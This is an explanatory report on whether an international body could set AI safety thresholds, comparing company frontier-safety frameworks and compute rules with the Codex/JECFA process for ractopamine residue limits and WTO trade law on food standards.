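# International Bodies for Setting AI Safety Thresholds: Scientific Process, Legitimacy and Status in Trade Law

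## AI safety thresholds and who sets them now

An AI safety threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an AI model must add safeguards, restrict access or stop work. When a company runs a dangerous-capability test on its newest model, it scores the model on tasks that matter for, say, growing and spreading a pathogen. Someone then has to decide whether the score is too high, but a regulator who receives the test report has no internationally agreed figure to compare it with. Food and medicines regulators often do, because international bodies publish limits for a pesticide residue in grain or an impurity in a tablet, and national authorities rely on them. Whether a comparable body could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, depends a good deal on what sort of limit it would set.

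### Capability, risk and compute

People use "threshold" for three different quantities. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards or restrictions must apply. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a "High" threshold for cyberattack, which a model reaches if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

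A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, given as probability and severity, above which an authority will not accept the risk. AI has hardly any, so this example comes from nuclear power. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four older industries. They report that the US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the probability of core damage is below 10^-4 per reactor-year (one event in ten thousand years of running a reactor) and that the probability of a large radioactive release is below 10^-6.

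A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The best-known threshold is the EU's, at 10^25 FLOP.

Lawmakers like compute as a measure because it can be estimated before anyone tests the model. For a typical language model, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

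Developers can train increasingly capable models with the same amount of compute. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer claimed better results than GPT-4o on several benchmarks for a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which by the same rule puts its training compute at roughly a third of the EU threshold. OpenAI also notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. Compute seems useful for choosing which models to examine more closely but poorly suited to judging which of them are dangerous.

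Capability is only one input to risk. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its model for finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, only to selected customers it had vetted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave the model the highest rating on its own scale. Releasing the same model to everyone would greatly increase the expected harm without changing the model's capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists other factors that affect the risk estimate: how well the safeguards hold, how widely the company deploys the model, what rival models already offer, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse.

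### What developers have set for themselves

Nearly all existing capability thresholds are in company policies. Anthropic describes the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards follow, for instance against misuse or theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. Eight of the policies contain conditions for halting development, and seven address elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities before scoring it.

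Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the best ones to compare because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all have them. Anthropic has two, called CB-1 and CB-2. The wording of CB-1 below follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions. The wording of CB-2 follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which paraphrases the May 2026 version.

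| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, where the model runs the equipment itself | A highly dangerous new threat; or the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1, in *CB Threat Models* | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and using weapons with potential for catastrophic damage |
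| Anthropic, CB-2, in ConductAtlas | Those who lack world-leading specialists, whom the model could replace | Developing new biological or chemical weapons from start to finish |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

A model that could guide a science graduate through making and releasing a nerve agent might well reach the lower threshold at all three companies, but the thresholds differ in less obvious cases. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can help create a known threat. The scale of the harm matters only through the company's general definition of "severe harm", which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic includes catastrophic potential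 in CB-1 itself. Google's critical level depends on expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold, because judging whether a model has reached it requires estimating how many people would try to cause harm and how many would succeed.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, while Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Google puts nuclear and radiological weapons in the same category as chemical and biological ones, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats them as a research topic with no threshold. OpenAI groups the weapons differently in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which puts all four kinds together.

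None of the six definitions specifies how much help is enough to reach the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The wording also changes. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic presents the new text as a clarification, but Anthropic (2026) writes in its own version history that the change "revises our threshold". The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

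Each of the three companies decides for itself whether its model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have crossed the safety threshold. The score alone does not decide the matter. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and then judges all the evidence as a whole. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

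Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. When a model triggers one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the model is "still distant" and the risk remains acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. An internal "governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

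*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's policy of that year, under which a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether certain safeguards were sufficient. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say over the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. That is more outside scrutiny than before, but the company still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework".

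On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI tested the model, disclosed the results and tightened its controls, which can be read as the system working.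 But it had also set the threshold itself, and it was rewriting its rules in the same few weeks.

The other episode concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which a model meets when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the test report for its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the report concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's rate of progress. A regulator would still need to know which of the two triggers a duty.

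Developers have given some of the reasons for a common limit. Google says that its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the whole field applies them. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, so a company's limit can depend on how its competitors behave. OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Late in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

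### Public thresholds and the Seoul commitments

Governments have so far based their legal thresholds mostly on training compute. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore treated as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can reject that argument, designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and change the threshold as technology advances. Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

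Other jurisdictions have chosen a figure ten times higher. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the site of a Geneva security-policy centre, reports that South Korea's AI law uses a threshold of roughly 10^26 FLOP, together with capability and social impact. It puts the top tier of a Chinese standards framework near the same figure, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress at a comparable level. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26.

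All these figures determine which developers have obligations to the authorities. The regulator cannot use them to answer the question about the test score. In the EU, too, developers who sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act decide for themselves what level of risk is unacceptable.

That division of labour goes back to the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. As Pistillo summarises them, the signatories promised to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable unless mitigated, apply the mitigations, and publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers later made similar promises. No government set a threshold for any of them, but in a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU undertook to work on shared thresholds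 for severe risks and to prepare proposals before Paris. The Paris declaration contained none, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

Since then, governments have made more progress on procedure than on limits. The GCSP article lists a US executive order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and a US plan, announced in May, for a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. It argues that the major powers now worry about the same four dangers (cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control) and could adopt 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as an international reference band. The article promotes a report that calls for such a compact, so its claims call for some caution. Even if it is right, the agreement it describes covers topics, testing, reporting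 and compute, but not what level of ability counts as dangerous. The 2026 proposals for a UN institution on AI start from much the same gap.

### What an international body could issue

A body seeking to fill the gap could produce four different things. The most modest is a vocabulary. ISO, the international standards organisation, already has one for risk management in general. For AI, Pistillo proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. A regulator could use this list to tell whether OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 refer to the same ability.

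A test method specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, how much effort testers put into eliciting its capabilities, and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model get the same result. In guidance cited by Pistillo, the British government asks for thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

A management process specifies who is responsible, when to assess, what to record and who must sign off. ISO 31000 sets out such a process for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894 does so for AI. Ziosi and colleagues compared five developers' frameworks with standards like these. They found the standards mature but abstract and slow to change, with ISO reviewing its standards every five years. The developers' frameworks were concrete and quick to change, but often did not explain why a threshold was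 set at a given level or how a test result translates into severity and likelihood.

A numerical limit, meaning a score or probability beyond which a model may not be released without further measures, is the hardest thing to issue, mainly because of that missing translation. Setting a limit on a score requires agreed terms and a test that gives repeatable results. Risk modellers then have to connect the score to harm. Reactor engineers can base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves and on decades of operation, but there is no comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. Scores also go out of date. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques keep getting more out of the same model.

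Even with a perfect risk estimate, someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly make this decision in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, but not all in the same way. France has a stricter figure for reactor failure than the United States. The United Kingdom relies less on fixed numbers and asks operators to show that reducing the risk further would be disproportionately expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, leaves specific thresholds to national authorities. States have not agreed on one number for reactors in almost seventy years, so they seem unlikely to agree on one for AI soon, at least on a question as broad as how much catastrophic risk is too much, though narrower questions may be easier.

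How well supported an international limit has to be also depends on how regulators would use it. A regulator can treat the limit as one piece of evidence and set its own, much as nuclear authorities do with IAEA standards that are not legally binding. It might instead adopt the limit as a default and give reasons whenever it departs from it. National law can create a presumption of conformity, under which the authorities treat anyone who follows a named standard as complying with the law unless someone shows the contrary. Legislators can write the standard into a statute by reference, or a treaty can bind the state to it. A regulator can also accept the international body's test method and results but set the limit itself. A rough figure is enough for consultation, but an authority that has to block a product because of the figure, and then defend that decision in court against the developer,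 needs to be able to show where the figure came from.

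## How a food safety limit is set

Food regulators can often trace a limit back to a particular dose in a particular experiment. One example is the limit for ractopamine, a drug that farmers in some countries add to feed to make pigs and cattle leaner. Since 2012, the international limit has been 10 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) per kilogram of pig or cattle muscle. The calculation behind that number is published and anyone can follow it line by line, but governments still split almost evenly over whether to adopt the limit.

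### Who does what

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) is the international body that adopts food standards. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), run it, and its members are 188 countries and the European Union. A Codex limit becomes law in a country only when its government makes it law, but even without that step, trade treaties give it some weight.

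Three groups take part in setting a food safety limit. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) does the risk assessment, which is a scientific estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. Its members are scientists who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They review toxicity studies and residue measurements and recommend limits. A specialised Codex committee of government delegations then decides whether to put those limits forward. For drugs given to farm animals, this is the Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods. Finally, the Commission, where every member has a seat, decides whether to adopt the limits. The Codex committee and the Commission do the risk management, which means deciding, partly on political grounds, what to do about the risk that JECFA has described.

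Governments also influence which questions go to the scientists. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the Commission agreed that year to put zilpaterol, a related drug, on JECFA's priority list. Most of the data come from the drug's manufacturer.

A Codex standard goes through eight steps:

1. The Commission decides to start work on it.
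2. The secretariat arranges a first draft. For a veterinary drug, this means circulating JECFA's recommended limits.
3. Governments and observer organisations send comments.
4. The specialised committee considers the comments and revises the text.
5. The Commission adopts the text as a draft standard.
6. Governments and observers comment again.
7. The committee goes over the draft a second time.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard.

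The Commission can skip Steps 6 and 7 if a text meets little opposition. It tries to decide by consensus, but its rules also allow a decision by a simple majority of the votes cast. A standard takes a little over four years on average. The ractopamine limits took eight years from JECFA's recommendation to adoption.

### From an experiment to a daily allowance

JECFA starts with studies in which toxicologists give animals, or occasionally people, increasing amounts of a substance. It looks for the highest dose at which they see no effect, called the no-observed-effect level (NOEL). JECFA then divides this dose by an uncertainty factor, also called a safety factor, to allow for what the study could not show. For an animal study, the usual factor is 100, which combines a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals with another factor of 10 because some people are more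 sensitive than others. The result is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines as the amount a person can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk.

The method assumes that a harmless dose exists. Toxicologists generally do not assume this for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, so JECFA had to account for the tumours found in mice and rats on high doses of ractopamine. These were leiomyomas, which are benign tumours of smooth muscle. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)*, the toxicology report for JECFA's 2004 meeting, explains why the committee thought there was still a safe dose. Other drugs of the same family cause the same tumours in rodents, and a drug that blocks the receptors they act on prevents the tumours. The tumours therefore seemed to come from ractopamine's ordinary action on those receptors, which fades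 at low doses. Most tests of ractopamine for genetic damage were also negative.

The remaining concern was the heart. Ractopamine is a beta-agonist, which means it stimulates some of the same receptors as adrenaline, and it makes the heart beat faster. The dose needed to cause this varied widely across the animal studies, with a NOEL of 2 µg per kilogram of body weight in dogs and 125 in rhesus monkeys. When JECFA first looked at the drug in 1992, it could not identify a NOEL for these effects. It set no ADI and asked for more evidence, including data from humans.

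The human study that JECFA eventually used had six participants, all healthy men, who weighed about 75 kg on average. They took a placebo and then single doses that rose from 5 to 40 milligrams, with two days between doses. At 40 milligrams, their heart rates rose by about 50 beats a minute and their hearts pumped about 90% more blood. At 15 milligrams, the increases were about 20 beats and 35%. The researchers saw only minor effects at 10 milligrams and apparently none at 5. They withdrew one man after the 25 milligram dose because of its effects on his heart. Elanco, the drug's manufacturer, sponsored the study and developed the protocol with the US Food and Drug Administration.

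The dose without effect was 5 milligrams in a man of 75 kg, or 67 µg per kilogram. JECFA had no need of a factor for the difference between animals and people. It used 10 for differences between individuals and a further 5 to protect sensitive people and to allow for the small number of volunteers:

67 µg/kg ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.34 µg/kg, rounded to 1 µg/kg of body weight per day

An adult who weighs 60 kg may therefore take in 60 µg a day. The rounding alone lowered the allowance by a quarter.

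Testing only six men, very few for a world standard, affects the result less than one might expect. Ungemach also gives statistical estimates of the NOEL with 95% confidence intervals, and the lowest bound for any main heart measurement is 35 µg/kg. Dividing that by 50 gives 0.7 µg/kg, about half of 1.34. The monkey data, which include animals given the drug every day for a year, produce a limit close to 1.34, since 125 divided by the usual 100 is 1.25.

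The choice of species matters much more. Dividing the dogs' 2 µg/kg by 100 would give an ADI of 0.02 µg/kg, one-fiftieth of the one JECFA set. The real threshold in dogs may be well above 2 µg/kg, since the next dose tested was 50 µg/kg. The committee preferred the monkey data because the volunteers' hearts had responded more like the monkeys' than the dogs'. This was a reasoned scientific judgement, but a more cautious panel could have set a much lower limit.

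People with heart disease are harder to account for. The extra factor of 5 allows for both them and the small sample, and no experiment shows that 5 is enough. Ungemach acknowledges that extrapolating from healthy volunteers to patients with chronic heart failure "would be complicated". JECFA could offer a margin of a stated size and reasons for each part of it, which critics could then challenge.

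### From the allowance to a limit on meat

JECFA also recommends maximum residue limits, which cap the drug's concentration in each kind of tissue, because a port inspector can have a piece of liver tested in a laboratory but cannot measure anyone's daily intake. To set these limits, JECFA started with the residues found in meat when farmers use the drug as recommended, rather than dividing the 60 µg among the different cuts (MacNeil and Soback, *Ractopamine Hydrochloride*, the residue report for the same meeting).

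They pooled measurements from pigs that had eaten feed with the highest recommended concentration and had gone to slaughter 12 hours after their last meal. The kidneys contained 27.6 µg/kg on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1. To get a figure that nearly all properly treated pigs would stay under, JECFA added three standard deviations to the average. It also multiplied by 0.89, because the measurements were of the drug's salt and the limit is for the drug itself:

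(27.6 + 3 × 22.1) × 0.89 ≈ 84 µg/kg

JECFA recommended a limit of 90 µg/kg for kidney. The same calculation for liver gives about 32 µg/kg, and JECFA recommended 40. Muscle and fat contained so little ractopamine that JECFA based the limit for them mainly on what laboratories could measure. It took 5 µg/kg as the smallest amount that an ordinary control laboratory could measure reliably, and doubled it to get a limit of 10 µg/kg.

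The committee checked the limits against the ADI only at this stage. It assumed that a person eats half a kilogram of meat and offal every day, all of it containing the maximum residue. The limits refer to the unchanged drug, but liver and kidney also contain substances the animal's body has made from it, so JECFA multiplied the figure for liver by 5 and the figure for kidney by 6.

| Food | Eaten per day | Residue limit | Multiplier for total residues | Resulting daily intake |
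|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 50 g | 90 µg/kg | × 6 | 27 µg |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 µg/kg | × 5 | 20 µg |
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 µg/kg | none | 3 µg |
| Fat | 50 g | 10 µg/kg | none | 0.5 µg |
| All four | 500 g | | | 50.5 µg |

The total is 84% of the 60 µg that a 60 kg adult may take in. It is about a hundredth of the 5 mg dose that had no apparent effect on the volunteers. Real diets should contain less. FAO (2010) reports that JECFA repeated the estimate in 2006 with typical residues instead of the maximum and got 9 µg a day.

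Pork with 11 µg/kg of ractopamine is over the limit, but there is no reason to think it would hurt anyone. The limit is roughly the most that meat should contain if the farmer has followed the instructions, and JECFA has checked that a heavy meat eater would still be within the ADI. If that person's daily intake had exceeded 60 µg, the committee could not have recommended these limits, and farmers would probably have had to stop feeding the drug earlier before slaughter.

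### Stuck at the last step

In 2007 the veterinary drugs committee agreed to send the limits to the Commission. The limits had reached Step 8 by 2008 and stayed there for four years.

China objected to the residue data, concerned that the original studies did not represent Chinese pig breeds, farming methods or diets, and that many people in China and elsewhere in Asia eat lung, stomach, heart and intestines. Laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing ran new studies on different breeds, and in 2009 the Commission asked JECFA to review them. Five experts did so in an electronic meeting in the first half of 2010. According to FAO, kidneys in the new studies contained much more ractopamine than those in the manufacturer's studies, but the highest intake the experts calculated with the standard diet was still about half the ADI.

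Estimated intakes were higher for people who ate a lot of offal. The experts simulated 80 years of daily meals using the data from Wuhan, which had the highest residues in muscle, liver and kidney. On the standard diet, intake exceeded the ADI on 1% to 2% of days, by up to about half. With 200 grams of kidney a day in place of the usual liver and kidney, intake exceeded the ADI on about half of all days. With 300 grams of lung a day, even the average intake exceeded the ADI in two of the three studies.

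JECFA concluded that its limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat could stay the same, and that lung might need specific measures. American Institute in Taiwan (2012), a paper from the office that represents US interests there, stresses the finding on existing limits. China could reasonably stress the finding on lung, which still had no limit.

European objections were also partly scientific. In April 2009 an EFSA panel found that JECFA should not have based an ADI on the human study, which began as a preliminary one. *The Codex Perspective on Ractopamine*, a livestock trade press article on The Cattle Site, quotes the panel's main complaint that attempts to set an ADI had not sufficiently considered groups at higher risk from drugs of this kind. The panel did agree with JECFA that ractopamine was unlikely to cause cancer in consumers.

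The EU had a broader objection that predated all of these studies. Since 1996 it had banned growth promoters of this kind and imports of meat from animals treated with them. Meat that met a residue limit, however low, would still have been banned.

Supporters of the limits argued that Codex had followed its own procedure and should complete it. *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate*, a 2012 article, reports that Brazil, Australia and the Philippines were among those unhappy about the delay, and that 27 countries already permitted residues of the drug in local or imported meat.

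The Commission asked a small group, the "Friends of the Chair", to look for a compromise. The report of the Commission's 2011 session records the EU's complaint that the talks had not always been transparent or neutral (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011).

The United States then asked for a vote. According to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate*, this departed from normal practice. The members first decided by 64 to 54, with six abstentions, to make the next ballot secret. In that ballot they voted on whether to vote on the limits at all, and the limits stayed at Step 8 for another year. Japan allowed ractopamine residues but did not side with the United States on the procedure. Some governments apparently did not object to the limits but still did not want Codex to adopt them this way.

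### The vote of 2012

The Commission took up the limits again in Rome in July 2012 and this time voted on them. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives the result as 69 in favour and 67 against, with seven abstentions, and UN News (2012) has the same figures. The margin was two votes, but an EU statement afterwards spoke of a "single vote difference", which makes sense because if one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied at 68 and the limits would have failed.

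Most of the EU's public criticism was about the method. In 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), a copy of the text on a pig-industry website, the EU argues that standards must be universally accepted to be universally applicable. EU ministers also had a legal worry. Draft conclusions of the Council of the European Union express concern that so narrow a majority could create a Codex standard, because these standards have carried more legal weight since the world trade agreements of the 1990s. The American delegation, however, considered the vote a success for science and for established Codex procedure.

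The vote changed little in the largest markets that had opposed the limits. eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that the EU would continue to ban meat produced with ractopamine, whether domestic or imported. China and Russia also kept their bans. Codex could not make any of them approve the drug, because it sets how much residue meat may contain and leaves each government to decide whether farmers may use the drug.

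The dispute was partly scientific, since EFSA doubted the human study and China had concerns about residues in lung. But JECFA had reached the same conclusion in 2004, 2006 and 2010, and further study would probably not have persuaded the EU, whose law had ruled out the drug eight years before there was an ADI. JECFA had answered how much ractopamine a person can safely eat. The EU was also asking whether farmers should give animals drugs to make them leaner at all, which toxicology cannot settle.

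An AI body could easily run into the same problem. Its experts might agree on how much a model helps an amateur attack a computer network, while some governments want such models on the market and others oppose them whatever the safeguards. A majority vote would produce a published threshold, but the governments that lost might ignore it. Waiting for consensus can also take years. Ractopamine was held up for four years at the last step, and during that time countries that wanted an international limit did not have one.

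### Why poorer states rely on Codex limits

Few governments could repeat the work behind the ractopamine limits. It included a 21-month study in mice, a two-year study in rats, a one-year study in monkeys, the human trial, and many experiments in which researchers fed pigs and cattle a radioactively labelled form of the drug and tracked it through their organs. Even evaluating these studies requires toxicologists, statisticians and residue chemists, and a food authority has to deal with hundreds of substances. Because JECFA does the assessment once, a ministry with a handful of scientists can write the four limits into its regulations. If the country exports meat, it can also cite them to buyers abroad.

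JECFA took some account of the ministry's need to enforce the limit. Better instruments could already measure about 2 µg/kg of ractopamine in muscle, but the committee based its limit on 5 µg/kg, which it thought a control laboratory with fairly standard equipment could measure. A stricter limit would have been of little use to a country that could not test for it.

Relying on Codex also means trusting data that the ministry may never see. FAO warns that most of JECFA's evaluations rest on unpublished studies owned by companies. A national authority can use the residue limit, but FAO says it should not register a drug based on an evaluation unless the owner of the data has given permission.

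A country without its own studies and surveys also has to take the standard diet on trust. China could question that diet because it had three national laboratories to run the studies and a national survey of what people eat. A smaller country where people eat a lot of lung or kidney might have the same problem but be unable to demonstrate it. The experts looked for international figures on how much offal people eat and found that such data were lacking.

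## How trade law gave food standards their force

Before 1995, a government that ignored a Codex limit took little legal risk, because the limits were only recommendations. They still are, but one of the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties that came into force on 1 January 1995 requires members to base their food safety rules on international standards, with some exceptions. A government that keeps out another country's meat may now have to defend its rule before a WTO tribunal, where the Codex limit and the science behind it count as evidence.

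### A treaty that points to Codex

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. It refers to the standards of other organisations and contains no residue limits of its own. Those organisations are Codex for food safety, the International Office of Epizootics for animal health, and the organisations working under the International Plant Protection Convention for plant health. Under the agreement, members also promise to "play a full part" in these bodies, as far as their resources allow.

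By May 1995, US law required the president to name an agency to inform the public about the standards these bodies were working on (Federal Register, 1995). In October, a British agriculture minister told Parliament that Codex residue limits were "not binding on codex member countries" and that the European ban on growth hormones also applied to imports (Hansard, 1995). She was right about Codex, but a non-binding limit can still strengthen or weaken a government's case in a dispute, and Article 3 of the treaty determines how.

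| What the government does | Its position if another member complains |
|---|---|
| Conforms to the standard, adopting it completely (Article 3.2) | The tribunal presumes that the rule complies with the treaty, unless the other side shows the contrary |
| Bases its rule on the standard, adopting some of its elements (Article 3.1) | It has no such presumption, but the other side must still make its case first |
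| Aims for more protection than the standard gives (Article 3.3) | The other side must still make its case first, but the rule needs scientific support |

A country that writes the Codex limits for ractopamine into its law, including 10 µg/kg for muscle, can rely on the presumption. One that allows only 2 µg/kg in muscle, or none, needs scientific support for the stricter limit.

That support must meet Article 5.1, which requires members to base their measures on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". A government can use an assessment by another country or an international organisation, so a ministry without toxicologists can cite JECFA's work.

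When the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, Article 5.7 allows a government to take a provisional measure based on the relevant information available. The government must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

### The hormone ban and the vote of 1995

The first big test of these rules concerned six hormones that make cattle grow faster. Three occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA).

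The European Communities, the predecessor of today's EU, prohibited hormones for farm animals in 1981. Member states could still allow five of the six, all but MGA, for growth promotion until Europe had studied them and made a decision. Ministers ended this exception with a directive in 1985. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive on procedural grounds in February 1988, and two weeks later the ministers adopted essentially the same text again. Vets could still use the natural hormones for treatment, but nobody could sell meat from cattle that had received any of the six for growth, wherever the cattle came from.

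In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, the Codex Commission adopted residue standards for the five hormones other than MGA. The vote, by secret ballot, was 33 to 29, according to Bevilaqua's *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence on European and National Food Policy*. Earthjustice, a campaign group critical of the WTO, reported seven abstentions in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* and objected that Codex was supposed to adopt standards by consensus.

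The United States and Canada then took the ban to the WTO. A three-person panel heard both complaints and ruled in August 1997 that Europe had broken the treaty. It found, among other things, that the ban was not based on the Codex standards and that no risk assessment supported it.

### The ruling of 1998

Both sides appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal. Its 1998 decision, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, overturned much of the panel's reasoning but still ruled against the ban.

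The panel reasoned that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it gives the same level of protection as that standard. This would have made "based on" mean the same as "conform to", and every government would have had to match Codex or justify the difference. The appeal judges disagreed for three reasons. First, the ordinary meanings differ, since a rule can be based on a standard without following all of it. Second, the treaty uses the two expressions in different places, and the judges assumed that the negotiators did this on purpose. Third, the treaty describes common standards as a future goal. Requiring members to conform at once would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law, and the judges would not assume, without much clearer wording, that sovereign states had agreed to this.

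The judges also corrected the panel on the burden of proof. Because a government that conforms to a standard is presumed to comply with the treaty, the panel had inferred that a government that does not conform must prove its compliance. The judges found this inference "bereft of basis" in the treaty. The complaining country must first present enough evidence and legal argument to establish a violation if the other side offers no rebuttal, and only then does the other side have to respond. The judges reasoned that shifting the burden merely because a government had chosen a different level of protection could amount to a penalty.

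Europe also argued that it did not need a risk assessment. Article 3.3 allows stricter measures either "if there is a scientific justification" or if they result from a level of protection chosen in accordance with Article 5, and Europe claimed to be using the first option. The judges admitted that the article was "not a model of clarity" but concluded that both options require a risk assessment under Article 5.1. A government may choose how much protection it wants, but it must show that a risk assessment reasonably supports its measure.

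The judges interpreted this requirement broadly. The assessment does not have to show a risk of any minimum size. It can include minority views, and a government may act on such a view in good faith if it comes from qualified and respected scientists. The assessment can also cover dangers that laboratory tests would not find, such as farmers misusing the hormones and inspectors failing to catch them. The panel had excluded misuse as a matter of risk management. The judges replied that the treaty never mentions risk management and that the panel could not use the distinction between assessing and managing risk to narrow what a risk assessment may cover.

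Europe lost because its evidence did not show that hormone residues in meat were dangerous. Studies of the residues, including JECFA's reports of 1988 and 1989, had found the five hormones safe if farmers followed good practice. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had shown that hormones of these kinds can cause cancer, but it had not examined the residues in meat from treated cattle.

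The evidence that came closest to supporting the ban was an estimate by George Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as prescribed. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the EU, although they applied an estimate for women to the whole population of 371 million. They decided that one scientist's opinion, which did not come from his own research on these residues, could not outweigh the studies that addressed them.

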